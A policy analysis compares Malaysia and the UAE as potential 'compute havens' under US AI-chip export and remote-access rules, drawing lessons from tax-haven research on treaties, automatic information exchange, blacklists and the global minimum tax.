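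American policy has since loosened in some ways and tightened in others. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier to get a licence for certain chip exports to China itself. In July the Bureau eased its rules for the Emirates, and in November it restricted renting. Unusually for an agency announcing its own regulation, the Bureau attributed the text of the November rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council.

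Because officials decide case by case, a president could approve large rentals to Chinese companies as part of a trade deal without changing the rule, or could suddenly tighten the rule. A host state that invests in strict customer checks may therefore find that the US government no longer cares about them, or wants something else in return for chips. This makes the rule a poor basis for a lasting international system.

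The rule's defenders can answer that no such system exists yet. A treaty would take years and need the consent of states that might profit from staying out, while the rule took effect three days after its release. The rule can also influence a host country that has no interest in screening, as long as data centre operators there want American chips.

### Chinese chips as another source of supply

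Chinese chips could give a compute haven a way around the rule, but the United States also claims authority over the best-known ones, Huawei's Ascend processors. In May 2025 the Bureau said it presumed that Huawei had needed American approval to make several Ascend models and had not obtained it. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025) concludes that this amounts to a worldwide ban on using, selling or financing those chips. Mondaq says more cautiously that a user "risks violating" the regulations and should check with the supplier.

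A data-centre company that also buys from Nvidia has good reason to respect this claim. One that has given up on American chips has much less to lose, although its bank may refuse to finance a purchase that could bring American penalties.

Huawei's limited supply has been a more practical obstacle. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and sell most or all of them in China. If each had about four-fifths of an H100's computing power, roughly the level of the Ascend 910C, the year's output would equal about 160,000 H100s, just over a quarter of Nusajaya's capacity. Huawei planned to make many more chips in 2026, so the 2025 figure is a poor guide to what it can export now.

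The November rule could change how many Chinese chips are available abroad. Chinese companies that can no longer rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia will want more of Huawei's chips at home, which leaves fewer for export at first. But their orders give Huawei money to expand production and improve its software, which could later benefit foreign buyers.

A state that filled its data centres with Ascend chips today would probably attract few ordinary customers, because most AI developers write their software for Nvidia's chips. It would depend largely on Chinese companies, which might prefer to use the same chips in China, where power is plentiful and no foreign government can interfere. A host with many ordinary customers would lose far more by losing access to Nvidia than it could earn from these companies. That will change if Chinese chips become good and plentiful enough for ordinary customers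 to choose them too.

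## South-East Asia and the Gulf as test cases

For about four years Chinese companies rented American AI chips in Malaysian data centres, and Malaysia had no screening law to stop them. The United Arab Emirates accepted American conditions on who could use the chips to get them. Malaysia and the Emirates are the closest real cases to a compute haven and its opposite. Neither is a clean test, because until November 2026 hardly any government required the screening that a haven would omit.

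### How Chinese companies came to rent in Malaysia

The first Chinese data centres in Malaysia had little to do with export controls. According to Asia Financial's *China May be Hit by Malaysia's Move to Slow Data Centre Growth*, the Chinese government called on its data-centre operators in 2021 to expand abroad, especially in Belt and Road countries such as Malaysia. The American controls came in October 2022 and gave Chinese companies a much stronger reason to rent Nvidia's best chips abroad, because they could no longer buy them.

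Washington allowed these rentals for years, according to Hindustan Times' *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling links*. Citing the news site The Information, the article says one of them began in 2022, before the controls, when Nvidia introduced the Chinese technology company Alibaba to Alice Huang, who ran a cloud business. Alibaba was to rent Nvidia hardware through her from a separate company, which later became Megaspeed. This ordinary commercial arrangement became much more valuable when the law changed.

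Malaysia had 117 approved data centre projects with a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026) reports that only 55 of them had begun operating by November 2026. Analysts at Kenanga Investment Bank count 12,300 megawatts of projects that have secured an electricity supply.

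In the first nine months of 2026, Malaysia approved data-centre and cloud projects worth 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion), which made up 35.2 per cent of all approved investment. Companies have not yet spent much of that money, but the government has announced these figures and would be embarrassed to lose the industry.

### How much of the demand is Chinese

Estimates of Chinese demand differ widely and mostly come from unnamed people. Several industry and government sources told The Straits Times that ByteDance leases about 90 per cent of the computing capacity in Johor, the state with roughly 60 per cent of Malaysia's data centres. A source familiar with DayOne, which developed the large Nusajaya site in Johor, said that ByteDance's TikTok had less than 40 per cent of the company's 2.3 gigawatts of bookings and used it for ordinary processors rather than AI chips. The source added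 that four of DayOne's five largest customers, including Oracle, were from outside Asia.

Both estimates could be roughly right. The first appears to be about capacity in use across Johor, and the second is about one company's bookings, including sites it has yet to build. The result also depends on whether one counts the company that signs the lease or the one that uses the machines. Oracle is American, but Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis named ByteDance as one of Oracle's top customers, so a hall leased to Oracle may run ByteDance's work. DayOne also had a reason to play down its Chinese business, because it was planning to list its shares in the United States.

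Malaysia's trade minister acknowledged that data centre operators had not yet told his ministry which Chinese companies they served, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). An analyst at MBSB Research found this understandable, since no rule had required operators to disclose their customers and most had signed confidentiality agreements. Many operators may not know themselves, because a co-location provider supplies the building, power and cooling to a tenant that brings its own chips, and has little view of who uses those chips over the network.

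Having no screening law creates a practical problem even for a government with no interest in denying China anything. When Washington changed its rules, Malaysia could not work out how much of its largest investment boom was at risk.

### Controls on exporting chips but not on renting them

American pressure on Malaysia was at first about smuggling. In March 2025 then trade minister Tengku Zafrul said Washington had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment involving Nvidia chips, according to Malay Mail's *Malaysia to boost export controls following US scrutiny* (2025). Singapore had just charged three men with fraud in a $390 million case involving servers that may have gone through Malaysia to China. Zafrul set up a task force with the digital minister and warned that enforcement "might sound easy, but it's not".

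In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring a permit for anyone exporting American high-performance AI chips or moving them through the country. The rule did not restrict what companies did with chips that stayed, so Chinese companies could go on renting them. MIDF, a Malaysian investment bank, expected the rule to have "zero impact" on data centres there and hoped it would placate Washington, according to The Sun Malaysia's *MITI’s AI chip export rule has no impact on Malaysia data centres*.

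The permit rule did roughly what the Americans had asked, though it could also be read as a deliberate way to keep the rental business while appearing cooperative. The request in March was about servers that failed to reach their intended data centres, and Washington itself tolerated renting chips inside a data centre.

Singapore's Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said in November 2026, "We do not enforce America's export controls," according to The Straits Times' *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*. He also said Singapore did not want companies to use it to get around those controls, and was working on a mechanism for the United States to enforce them itself. Singapore investigates companies under its own laws, for example over false declarations to suppliers. It can therefore help the United States without adopting a rule against Chinese customers.

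In July 2025, when a draft American rule on chip shipments to Malaysia and Thailand became public, a manager at the data-centre builder Damac Digital urged the Thai government to tighten its own export controls, according to the Bangkok Post's *Jitters over ban on AI chip exports*. He feared that Thailand would otherwise lose access to the latest technology. Another executive instead suggested turning to Chinese technology if the Western supply stopped.

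### The allegations against Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, bought Nvidia chips reportedly worth billions of dollars. The US Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024 over possible export violations, and Singapore opened its own investigation in February 2025. In June 2025, American agents and Singaporean officials jointly inspected the company and Nvidia stopped selling to it, according to The Business Times' *US agents, Singapore officials conducted Megaspeed check in June 2025* (2026). The Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List on 23 November 2026, about 17 months after the inspection.

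Politics partly explains the timing. News reports had said that some American officials suspected Alice Huang, by then a former chief executive of Megaspeed, of ties to Chinese intelligence, and Nvidia's chief executive had resigned for eleven days over his relationship with her. China calls the spying accusation groundless. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican, then demanded to know why the blacklisting had taken so long, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). A host government trying to predict American enforcement from this case would have seen investigators work quietly for two years before officials suddenly acted over two weeks.

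Accounts of the case often confuse two allegations. One is that Megaspeed physically diverted chips to China, which would break American law. The other, from the New York Times, is that its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a Johor data centre owned by the Malaysian company YTL. If true, that would be the kind of rental Washington had long allowed, though the Bureau of Industry and Security now says that some rentals already needed a licence.

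Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with American export controls. YTL calls reports that it helped transfer chips to Chinese customers "completely untrue". Alibaba says that its Singapore subsidiary Apex, one of the seven listed companies, has never diverted restricted chips and that it will contest the listing. MSFusion, a Malaysian company on the list, denies any shareholding link with Megaspeed, according to *Speedmatrix Among Three Malaysian Firms Added To US Trade Blacklist*. American officials based the listing on what they call a "significant risk" of diversion, not on a finding that diversion took place.

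Company records show how hard it would have been to screen these customers properly. According to The Business Times, Megaspeed named MSFusion as a wholly owned subsidiary in 2024, but by 2026 MSFusion's only shareholder was a company in the Cayman Islands. Speedmatrix had a Singaporean parent, so a check of its immediate ownership would not have revealed a Chinese connection. Its link to Alibaba was financial, through Apex, which had provided funding and to which Speedmatrix had pledged its equipment as security. To find such links, a data centre would have had to ask who financed its tenant and who used the chips, as well as who owned the tenant.

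### Malaysia's response in November 2026

On 12 November Johari Abdul Ghani, the current trade minister, said the government had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). The next day his ministry said it was working with the customs service to find out whether Speedmatrix had re-exported any chips. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said there was no sign that it had.

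Washington announced the rule on remote access on 16 November. Two days later, before the rule took effect, Johari told data-centre operators to follow American rules. "If you are not prepared to comply, then you should not operate in Malaysia," he said in Shenzhen, where China was hosting a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. On 24 November, within a day of the blacklisting, his ministry said it would advise all operators not to host or serve the seven companies.

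Johari gave commercial reasons in Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*. He argued that because Malaysia does not make the chips, a data centre that wants American ones must accept American conditions. He expected American authorities to check the customers, and wanted them to tell Malaysia which companies were bringing in chips. He did not say that Chinese customers were dangerous, or that Malaysia should decide whom its data centres may serve.

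The disclosure law he had announced on 12 November could bring Malaysia closer to customer screening than the law's first description suggested. Operators would have to report their chip imports and power use, and name themselves and their hyperscale customers (the very large cloud companies). The ministry also expects to use the law to collect information on customers from China. However, operators would have to declare only chips that are subject to American export controls. An operator whose site contains only Huawei chips might have nothing to declare, depending on whether Malaysia accepts the American claim to control those chips too.

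Malaysia yielded within two days, but had to give up little. By late November it had issued a statement and an advisory notice and was drafting a law. It had not itself ordered any operator to drop ByteDance or Alibaba. Operators with large Chinese customers have until February 2027 to get an American licence, and what Malaysia does about those that fail to get one will be a better test of how far it has yielded.

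### Why the banks stopped lending

The banks reacted as quickly as the government did. Data-centre companies in the Asia-Pacific region had borrowed about $49 billion since 2023, up from almost nothing, according to Bloomberg's figures. Customer contracts often secured these loans, as The Business Times' *'Data centre financing may hit the brakes'* explains, and many of those customers were Chinese. If a Chinese tenant cannot legally use the chips, it may stop paying rent, and chips pledged as collateral have fewer potential renters.

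NDTV's *Billions In Data Centre Deals Grind To Halt After Chip Curbs*, a Bloomberg report, lists several deals in trouble, based mostly on unnamed people close to the talks:

| Borrower | Loan sought | Country of data centre | Reported Chinese customer | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge Data Centres | $6.6 billion | Malaysia | ByteDance | Some lenders delayed a decision |
| Aolani | $480 million | Malaysia | ByteDance | Lenders stopped work on it |
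| Digital Halo | $372 million | Malaysia | Alibaba | One bank declined |
| GMI Cloud | $300 million | Thailand | Tencent | At least one fund declined |

The four loans total about $7.8 billion, or 16 per cent of what the region's data-centre companies had borrowed since 2023. Bridge's loan makes up most of that, and its lenders had only delayed it. Some bankers described Aolani's loan as dead, according to The Straits Times' *Banks pause US$480 million chip loan tied to China’s ByteDance*, although the company said it was working with regulators to go ahead lawfully. DayOne and the Australian company Firmus also paused plans to sell shares to the public.

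Banks in effect began applying American policy through private contracts before any host state had made it law. When Bridge borrowed $2.8 billion in March 2025, a lawyer quoted by Lindberg in *AI advancements turn Asian data centres into magnets for loan deals* warned that investors might abandon projects tied to Chinese companies. By autumn 2026 lenders were asking for large termination fees and earlier repayment on chips meant for Chinese customers. One proposed term would have made GMI Cloud repay its whole loan at once if the US government put Tencent on a list of restricted parties.

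The rule was only one cause of the pause. A fall in AI shares had already made some lenders nervous, and the turmoil at Nvidia probably added to their worries. The pause may also be short. A banker in Kuala Lumpur expected three to six months of uncertainty, and the trade lawyer Ben Kostrzewa thought the rule would slow the market without stopping it. But analysts at S&P Global Ratings expected lenders to stay more cautious "even if the new rule were reversed tomorrow".

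American customers reduce what Malaysia stands to lose from screening. The Malaysian builders that Kenanga follows work mainly for companies such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and the bank expects demand to shift further towards American customers, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026). The United States was also Malaysia's largest foreign investor in the first nine months of 2026, with about 60 billion ringgit compared with 38 billion from China. Under the break-even model, a host with this much ordinary business has good reason to accept screening early, though one that depended almost entirely on Chinese tenants might have held out longer.

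### Why Malaysia was a haven by default

Malaysia offered land, power, fast permits and closeness to Singapore. Like most countries, including the United States, it had no screening law, but it did not set out to attract customers that way.

The case for calling Malaysia a deliberate haven is stronger for the period after March 2025. The government knew by then that Washington worried about Chinese access to its chips, and that Chinese companies were among the largest tenants in Johor. It controlled chip exports but did not ask who used the chips. This was convenient because a list of Chinese customers could have lost Malaysia either those customers or American goodwill. Even so, a government that wanted to be a haven would probably have defended the business when Washington moved against it, whereas Malaysia told operators to comply or leave.

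The default still let Chinese companies obtain much of the computing power that export controls were meant to deny them, though no state offered itself as a haven. Unlike Argentina's president, Malaysia's government did not advertise lax rules, so someone watching for such advertising would have missed Malaysia.

### The Emirates' bargain

The Emirates began from a weaker position with Washington than Malaysia did. G42, the country's leading AI company, had used Huawei equipment and invested in Chinese technology companies. In January 2024 the chairman of the House of Representatives' committee on China asked the Commerce Department to consider export restrictions on G42. The company rejected the allegations. It said it was removing its Chinese equipment and had sold its Chinese holdings. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and the deal came with security assurances to both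 the American and Emirati governments.

The larger bargain followed in May 2025, when President Trump visited Abu Dhabi and the two governments announced a five-gigawatt AI campus there. According to the White House's fact sheet, the Emirates promised to bring its national-security rules closer to American ones, protect American technology from diversion, and finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those at home. The two governments said they would reserve the campus's computing power for large American cloud companies and other approved providers, with know-your-customer checks on its users. In return, Reuters reported, a preliminary agreement would let the Emirates import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42.

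The chips came more slowly than that. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, about a third of its reported yearly share, if it met security and reporting requirements. Microsoft said the same month that it had brought the equivalent of 21,500 older A100 chips into the Emirates and held licences for 60,400 more. The licence exemption of July 2026 made shipments easier for approved companies.

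The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE, the one-gigawatt cluster for OpenAI and its partners on the campus, were due to open in 2026. At the end of November 2026, The National still described the cluster as a future project. It put the expected cost of the whole campus at more than $30 billion. Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt implies that equipping all five gigawatts would cost about $190 billion, so The National's figure can cover only part of the plan.

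The Emirates continued to make commitments. In January 2026 it joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on the AI supply chain, and in November it was one of nine partners that pledged to safeguard sensitive AI technology.

Critics in Congress doubted from the start that such promises were enough. John Moolenaar, the Republican who now chairs the House committee on China, wanted guardrails that the United States could verify. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, answered that smuggling was easy to detect, because the machines come in racks weighing about two tonnes and an inspector can count them. Counting racks is a good check against physical diversion, but it does not show who is using the machines remotely. The bargain therefore depends on customer records and on whether anyone outside the Emirates can audit them.

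Other critics objected to moving so much computing power to an authoritarian state, whatever checks it made on customers. Screening that keeps Chinese companies out does not stop the Emirati government from using the chips itself, for example in surveillance.

The Emirates shows that a host can want strict checks when they are a condition of getting scarce hardware, but accepting them did little to speed up its build-out. By October 2026, DayOne's site at Nusajaya in Malaysia had more than twice the capacity of Stargate UAE's planned first phase, although Malaysia had promised Washington no customer checks. Until November 2026, a government comparing the two might reasonably have concluded that staying quiet worked better than bargaining. The new licence requirement for Malaysian companies reversed that advantage. The Emirates now has a list of approved companies, while Malaysia waits for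 decisions case by case.

### If Washington had not cared

If the United States had never restricted chip sales to China, Chinese companies would have had much less reason to rent in Malaysia. They could have bought the chips and run them at home, where power is plentiful. Johor would still have grown because of Singapore's shortage of land and power and because of American cloud companies, but the haven trade would hardly exist. The Emirates would have had little reason to offer customer checks, and G42 might have kept its Chinese suppliers.

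The more revealing case is a supplier state that restricts sales but ignores renting, because it is close to what happened between late 2022 and November 2026. In those years Malaysia passed no screening law, its operators signed Chinese tenants, and banks financed them. The main domestic constraints were shortages of power and water. Nothing suggests that Malaysia would have introduced customer checks on its own, since its trade minister cited American control of the chips as the reason to comply.

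If Washington lost interest now, Malaysia would probably return to something like its earlier position, though not at once. It might keep the disclosure law to manage electricity, and lenders would remember how quickly a tenant can become a liability. But Johari has tied compliance to the wish to buy American chips, and the Emirates made their promises partly in exchange for them. Neither government has given another reason to keep turning away Chinese customers once its access to chips no longer depends on doing so.

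## What tax havens show about states that stay out

Tax havens have been under pressure to reveal their customers since the late 1990s, whereas Malaysia and the Emirates have dealt with Washington over AI chips for only a few years. Economists have measured what happened when some havens agreed and others did not. Only some of their findings carry over to computing power, because money moves far more easily than a data centre.

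### How a tax haven earns its living

*What is a tax haven*, a guide by the investigative journalism network ICIJ, explains that havens earn much of their income from fees on shell companies, which usually exist only on paper. One office building in the Cayman Islands houses 19,000 of them. The business also employs lawyers, accountants and secretaries. Mauritius has said that 5,000 people would lose their jobs if it stopped being a haven.

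Low taxes suit a small territory because it has little tax revenue of its own to lose. Suppose its local companies make $100 million a year in profits, which it taxes at 20 per cent. Cutting the rate to 1 per cent costs it $19 million. If the low rate attracts $10 billion in profits from foreign companies, the territory collects $100 million from them. A large country whose companies make $1 trillion would lose $190 billion from the same cut, and would have to attract $19 trillion of foreign profits to make up for it. The Cayman Islands Government relies on duties and fees instead, but it has the same advantage because foreigners pay a large part of the fees.

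Unlike cutting taxes, leaving out customer screening doesn't reduce a large country's tax revenue, so being small is no advantage to a compute haven. Small states also lack the electricity for large data centres. A compute haven is therefore more likely to be a medium-sized or large country than a small island.

A state that stays out of screening to attract data centres would keep less of what its customers pay than a tax haven does. Registering a company costs a haven almost nothing, so the fee is nearly all profit, while most of the money spent on a data centre goes abroad to pay for chips and other equipment. But small tax havens could still register the companies that rent the chips, since a company registered in the Cayman Islands can rent chips in Johor.

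### Why well-governed countries become havens

About 15 per cent of countries are tax havens, and almost none of those are badly governed, according to *Which countries become tax havens* (Dharmapala and Hines, 2009). The paper compares havens with other countries on an index of political stability, the rule of law, control of corruption, government effectiveness and citizens' political voice. Havens averaged 0.73 and other countries −0.13, on a scale where the world average is about 0 and the standard deviation is about 1.

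Havens are also richer and smaller than other countries, so Dharmapala and Hines allowed for income, population, region and distance from the main sources of capital. They estimate that a typical country of under a million people has a 26 per cent chance of being a haven if it is governed about as well as Brazil, and a 61 per cent chance if it is governed about as well as Portugal. This estimate comes from only 56 countries and territories and is borderline statistically significant. The link between governance and haven status is firmer in their full sample of 208.

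According to one study, low taxes attract investors only to places they trust. Among the 28 better-governed countries in its data on American investment, a tax rate ten percentage points lower went with about 90 per cent more investment. Among the other 27, tax rates made no measurable difference. A badly governed country that cut its taxes would therefore lose revenue and gain little in return.

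Causation could also run the other way, since the money havens earn may help them govern well. Dharmapala and Hines couldn't test this by following countries over time, because all the havens on their list had been havens since at least the early 1980s. A master's thesis by Flystveit and Oyna, which used an index of financial secrecy instead of a list of havens, found no clear causal link between financial secrecy and governance in general, but did find that low corruption mattered.

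The finding should apply even more strongly to data centres. The owner of a shell company risks a registration fee and whatever money the company holds, while the owner of a large data centre risks billions of dollars in equipment that a government could seize. The most likely compute havens are therefore countries with working courts and dependable officials, such as Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates. But good government also attracts ordinary customers, and a host country with many of them has more to lose if the United States cuts off its chip supply.

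### Why the last haven has the most to gain

Suppose customers who want secrecy spend $900 million a year, and the havens share this equally.

| Havens still open | Yearly income of each |
|---|---|
| 10 | $90 million |
| 3 | $300 million |
| 1 | $900 million |

If larger states impose a penalty that costs each haven $200 million a year, ten havens would each lose money by staying open. As some close, the rest earn more. With five left, each earns $180 million, so one more closes. The remaining four then earn $225 million each, which is more than the penalty, so they stay open.

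Buying out the havens one at a time would also become more expensive with each closure. If each haven received what it was earning just before it closed, the payments would total about $2.6 billion a year, compared with $900 million if all ten received their original $90 million each.

Elsayyad and Konrad (2012) developed this argument in *Fighting multiple tax havens*, using a model in which one high-tax country pays two havens to close. Some investors have ties to one haven, some go wherever the fee is lowest, and the rest keep their money at home. Elsayyad and Konrad chose payments over threats mainly for simplicity, and note that carrying out a threat is costly too.

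As an example of the model, suppose the country's residents own 100 units of capital. Of these, 60 always stay at home, 10 always go to each of the two havens, and 20 go to whichever haven charges less. The tax at home is 10 per cent, so neither haven can charge more than that. Each haven can earn 1 from its loyal investors alone, and because the havens compete for the other 20 units, it earns no more than that on average. If one haven closes, its loyal investors bring their money home. The other haven can then charge 10 per cent on 30 units and earn 3.

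If the country offers to pay only when both havens accept, neither can become the only haven left, so each will settle for 1 and the total is 2. If the country approaches them one after the other, the first still settles for 1 but the second asks for 3, for a total of 4. Suppose each unit of tax revenue is worth 1.5 to the country, because raising it in other ways would damage the economy. Closing both havens is then worth about 2.7, so only the joint offer is worth making. In the model, the country is worse off with one haven than with two, because its residents pay the remaining haven's higher fees.

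Elsayyad and Konrad conclude that a single agreement covering all tax havens is cheaper than closing them one at a time. If governments have to close them one at a time, they should start with the most successful haven. The November 2026 chip rule comes fairly close to this advice. Its limit on serving restricted customers applies in every foreign country, and its extra licence requirement covers Malaysia, the largest data-centre host in South-East Asia.

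A compute haven would also gain if its rivals quit, but less than a tax haven does, because a bank can accept almost unlimited deposits while a data centre can only rent out the chips it has. If ten compute havens each rented 50,000 H100s to restricted customers and nine of them quit, the last would need 500,000 to take over the whole trade. That is nearly as many as the entire Nusajaya site, and Washington could refuse to let the haven have them.

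Higher prices in the last compute haven would also be less of a problem for the states that screen. In the tax model, the high-tax country's own residents pay the fees, whereas higher prices for computing power would be paid mainly by companies that the screening states want to hold back. If those companies could then afford less computing power, closing nine havens out of ten would be worthwhile even if the tenth never agreed to screen. Closing the nine would be less useful for detecting dangerous training runs, because a developer willing to pay the higher price could still train in secret.

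### Where the money went after the G20 treaties

In April 2009 the G20, a group of large economies, threatened tax havens with sanctions unless each signed at least 12 treaties to exchange bank information. Havens signed more than 300 by the end of the year. Many were worthless to tax collectors, since almost a third of the treaties havens signed that year were with other havens.

Johannesen and Zucman (2014), in *The End of Bank Secrecy*, measured how treaties with tax havens affected bank deposits. The Bank for International Settlements gave them confidential quarterly figures, from late 2003 to mid-2011, for how much residents of each country had deposited in each of 13 havens. They could therefore see whether French deposits in Switzerland, for example, fell after the two countries signed a treaty, compared with deposits where the depositor's country and the haven had not signed one.

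After a country signed a treaty with a haven, its residents' deposits there fell by about 11 per cent. Companies with no interest in hiding money own some of these deposits, so the fall among tax evaders was probably larger, about 22 per cent if such companies own half. But the havens' total deposits stayed at around $2.7 trillion. Each additional treaty that a country signed raised its residents' deposits by about 1.2 per cent in each haven with which it had no treaty. Deposits grew by 60 per cent in Cyprus, which signed only two treaties that met the international standard, and fell by 15 per cent in Guernsey, which signed 19.

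Restricted customers could switch countries almost as quickly as these depositors, because they only have to copy their software and data to another provider. But if the new provider has no spare chips, somebody has to build a data centre, which took about 18 months for the first buildings at Nusajaya. Screening in one country would therefore drive up prices elsewhere before it led to much new construction. That delay gives other governments time to act, whereas the tax evaders had already moved their money.

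The treaties were also weak because a government had to name the taxpayer and explain its suspicions before it could get any information. The United States made only 894 such requests from 2006 to 2010. In 2008, one Swiss bank admitted it had more than 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts. Similarly, a host state that investigated computing customers only when another government named them would leave most secret projects undiscovered.

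### Automatic exchange, with the United States left out

In 2014 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published the Common Reporting Standard. It requires banks and other financial institutions to identify their foreign account holders and report their balances and income every year. The bank's government then passes the information to the holder's country of residence, which doesn't have to suspect anything first. *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency*, a review of research at the EU Tax Observatory, reports that 125 tax administrations were taking part by 2025 (Parrinello, 2026).

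Casi, Spengel and Stage (2020), in *Cross border tax evasion after the common reporting standard*, found that the standard reduced foreign deposits in tax havens by 11.5 per cent. Using data from late 2014 to September 2017, they compared the deposits of EU and OECD residents in havens with those in other foreign countries, before and after each host country passed its law to implement the standard. A 2021 summary from the Norwegian School of Economics, *Cross-border tax evasion after the common reporting standard*, gives the fall as about $45 billion.

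Over roughly the same period, deposits in the United States rose by about $55 billion. The United States is the only major financial centre outside the standard, which makes it attractive to people who want secrecy. In a working version of the study, Casi and colleagues estimated that deposits there became 10.9 per cent higher than in other countries that are not tax havens. The figures don't show that this money came from the havens. Rising American interest rates may also have attracted deposits.

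The United States already gets much of the information it wants through its own Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act. Foreign banks must report on their American customers or lose 30 per cent of certain payments from the United States. But Washington gives other governments much less information in return. *Rethinking the United States's Approach to Fighting Tax Evasion*, a law-journal commentary, urges the country to join the common standard and suggests a similar penalty to bring in the remaining holdouts. Few governments could bear the consequences of imposing such a penalty on the United States itself.

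The last haven can therefore be a large state that others cannot easily punish. The United States could become that haven for computing power, since it has most of the computing power in the world's known AI clusters and appears to have no customer screening law. Its absence from an international scheme would matter little for keeping computing power from Chinese companies, because it has its own reasons to do that. But its absence would matter more for detecting dangerous training runs than the absence of all the small states together, because many of the largest runs take place in the United States.

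### What automatic exchange has achieved

The best evidence of success comes from Denmark, where automatic exchange may have closed about 70 per cent of the gap between the tax due on offshore wealth and the tax paid. Parrinello notes that much of the money stayed offshore, but the Danish authorities could now see it. He warns that other countries may do less well, since they may receive poorer information or be less able to use it.

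The wealth that tax havens report is still about 40 per cent lower than researchers' estimates of what they hold. Poor enforcement probably explains some of the difference. One study that Parrinello cites found that strong enforcement in a haven increased the return of money by up to 73 per cent, while weak enforcement had no effect. A customer-screening law might also have no effect if nobody enforced it.

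Shell companies are another reason for the gap. In data from 16 countries, companies and other legal entities held only 3 per cent of the reported accounts but 48 per cent of the wealth. Tax authorities could usually match an account to a taxpayer when an individual held it directly. But Denmark and Britain could identify the true owners of only 60 per cent of the "passive" entities, which mainly hold money and investments. "Active" businesses don't have to reveal their owners, and the customer initially declares which kind it is.

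Another weakness is that a bank can leave the reporting to someone else. Leaked records from a bank in the Isle of Man showed that it did not have to report 81 per cent of the wealth its customers from participating countries held there. The duty fell instead on investment funds, trust companies and other small firms, some of which the customers controlled, so those customers were in effect reporting on themselves.

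Of all the evidence on tax havens, this is the most relevant to computing power, because a shell company hides its owner in the same way whether it rents chips or holds a bank account. If a cloud company could pass its duty to check customers to a reseller, a restricted customer could set up its own reseller and approve itself. Just as some tax evaders acquire a second citizenship so that banks report them to the wrong country, a Chinese developer might move its headquarters and ownership to Singapore to pass a nationality test.

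A large computing customer is harder to hide than a bank account because its bill is so large. The difficulty is identifying who owns it. A rule requiring the provider to refuse any very large customer whose owners it can't identify could address this, and would affect few customers.

Some people also avoided the standard by moving their wealth into assets it didn't cover. About 9 per cent of the money that left tax havens between 2013 and 2016, roughly $45 billion, went into British property. A computing customer could similarly avoid screening by buying and running its own chips, if the rules covered only companies that rent computing power to others.

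### The Financial Action Task Force's lists

The Financial Action Task Force keeps two lists of countries with weak safeguards against money laundering. Countries that agree to a reform plan go on its "grey list". The "black list" is for the worst cases, which in 2025 were Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. The Task Force automatically asks for extra checks only on customers from blacklisted countries, but many banks also become more cautious about customers from grey-listed ones.

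Grey-listing can be expensive. In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Kida and Paetzold estimated that it reduced capital inflows to emerging and developing countries by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. In a 2016 study of international payments, Collin, Cook and Soramäki found that listed countries received up to 10 per cent fewer payments. The effect of listing is hard to separate from the effect of the problems that led to it, since investors may already be leaving a country whose institutions are failing.

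Other lists have achieved less. Elsayyad and Konrad cite a study by Kudrle that found that the OECD's campaign against tax havens, including its list, had no significant effect on foreign portfolio investment in the Cayman Islands or other havens. Those investors had come for the secrecy that the OECD objected to, so its disapproval gave them little reason to leave.

A list of countries with poor customer screening could work well against hosts that need foreign loans to build data centres. Even without such a list, banks paused lending to several projects with Chinese tenants in November 2026. The Emirates also cared enough about its standing to carry out reforms to get off the money-laundering grey list, which it was on from March 2022 to February 2024. But money-laundering lists affect a country's whole financial system, while a computing list might affect only its data centres. Data centres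 already built and paid for could keep running, and if a host serves mostly restricted customers, being listed might even help it attract more of them.

### How the global minimum tax removes a haven's gain

The global minimum tax works even if havens don't change their laws. It applies to corporate groups with yearly revenue of at least €750 million and sets a minimum rate of 15 per cent in each country where they operate. If a group pays less than that in one country, the parent company's home state can collect the difference. If the home state doesn't, other countries where the group operates can collect it.

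Suppose a group books $1 billion of profit in a haven with no corporate tax. Under the minimum tax, its home state can collect $150 million, so the group no longer gains from the haven's zero rate. If the haven introduces its own 15 per cent tax, the group pays the same amount but the haven gets the money. A haven that stays out therefore gives up $150 million without becoming any more attractive to that group.

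Havens can still compete for smaller companies. *A Global Minimum Tax for Large Firms Only* (2024) models their response to a minimum rate close to 15 per cent and finds that they set a lower rate for small multinationals. In the model, havens lose revenue overall, but less than other countries gain. A customer-screening rule that applied only above a threshold would leave havens a similar market in smaller customers. Those customers could do more damage than small taxpayers if a few hundred chips were enough for a dangerous project.

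The tax also falls less heavily on real investment than on profits that exist only on paper. A group can exclude a share of its payroll and of the value of its buildings and equipment, eventually 5 per cent of each, from the profit on which it owes the extra tax. For a $38 billion data centre, 5 per cent would exclude $1.9 billion of profit in the first year, and less as the equipment loses value. A tax holiday can therefore keep much of its value for a data centre but not for a shell company.

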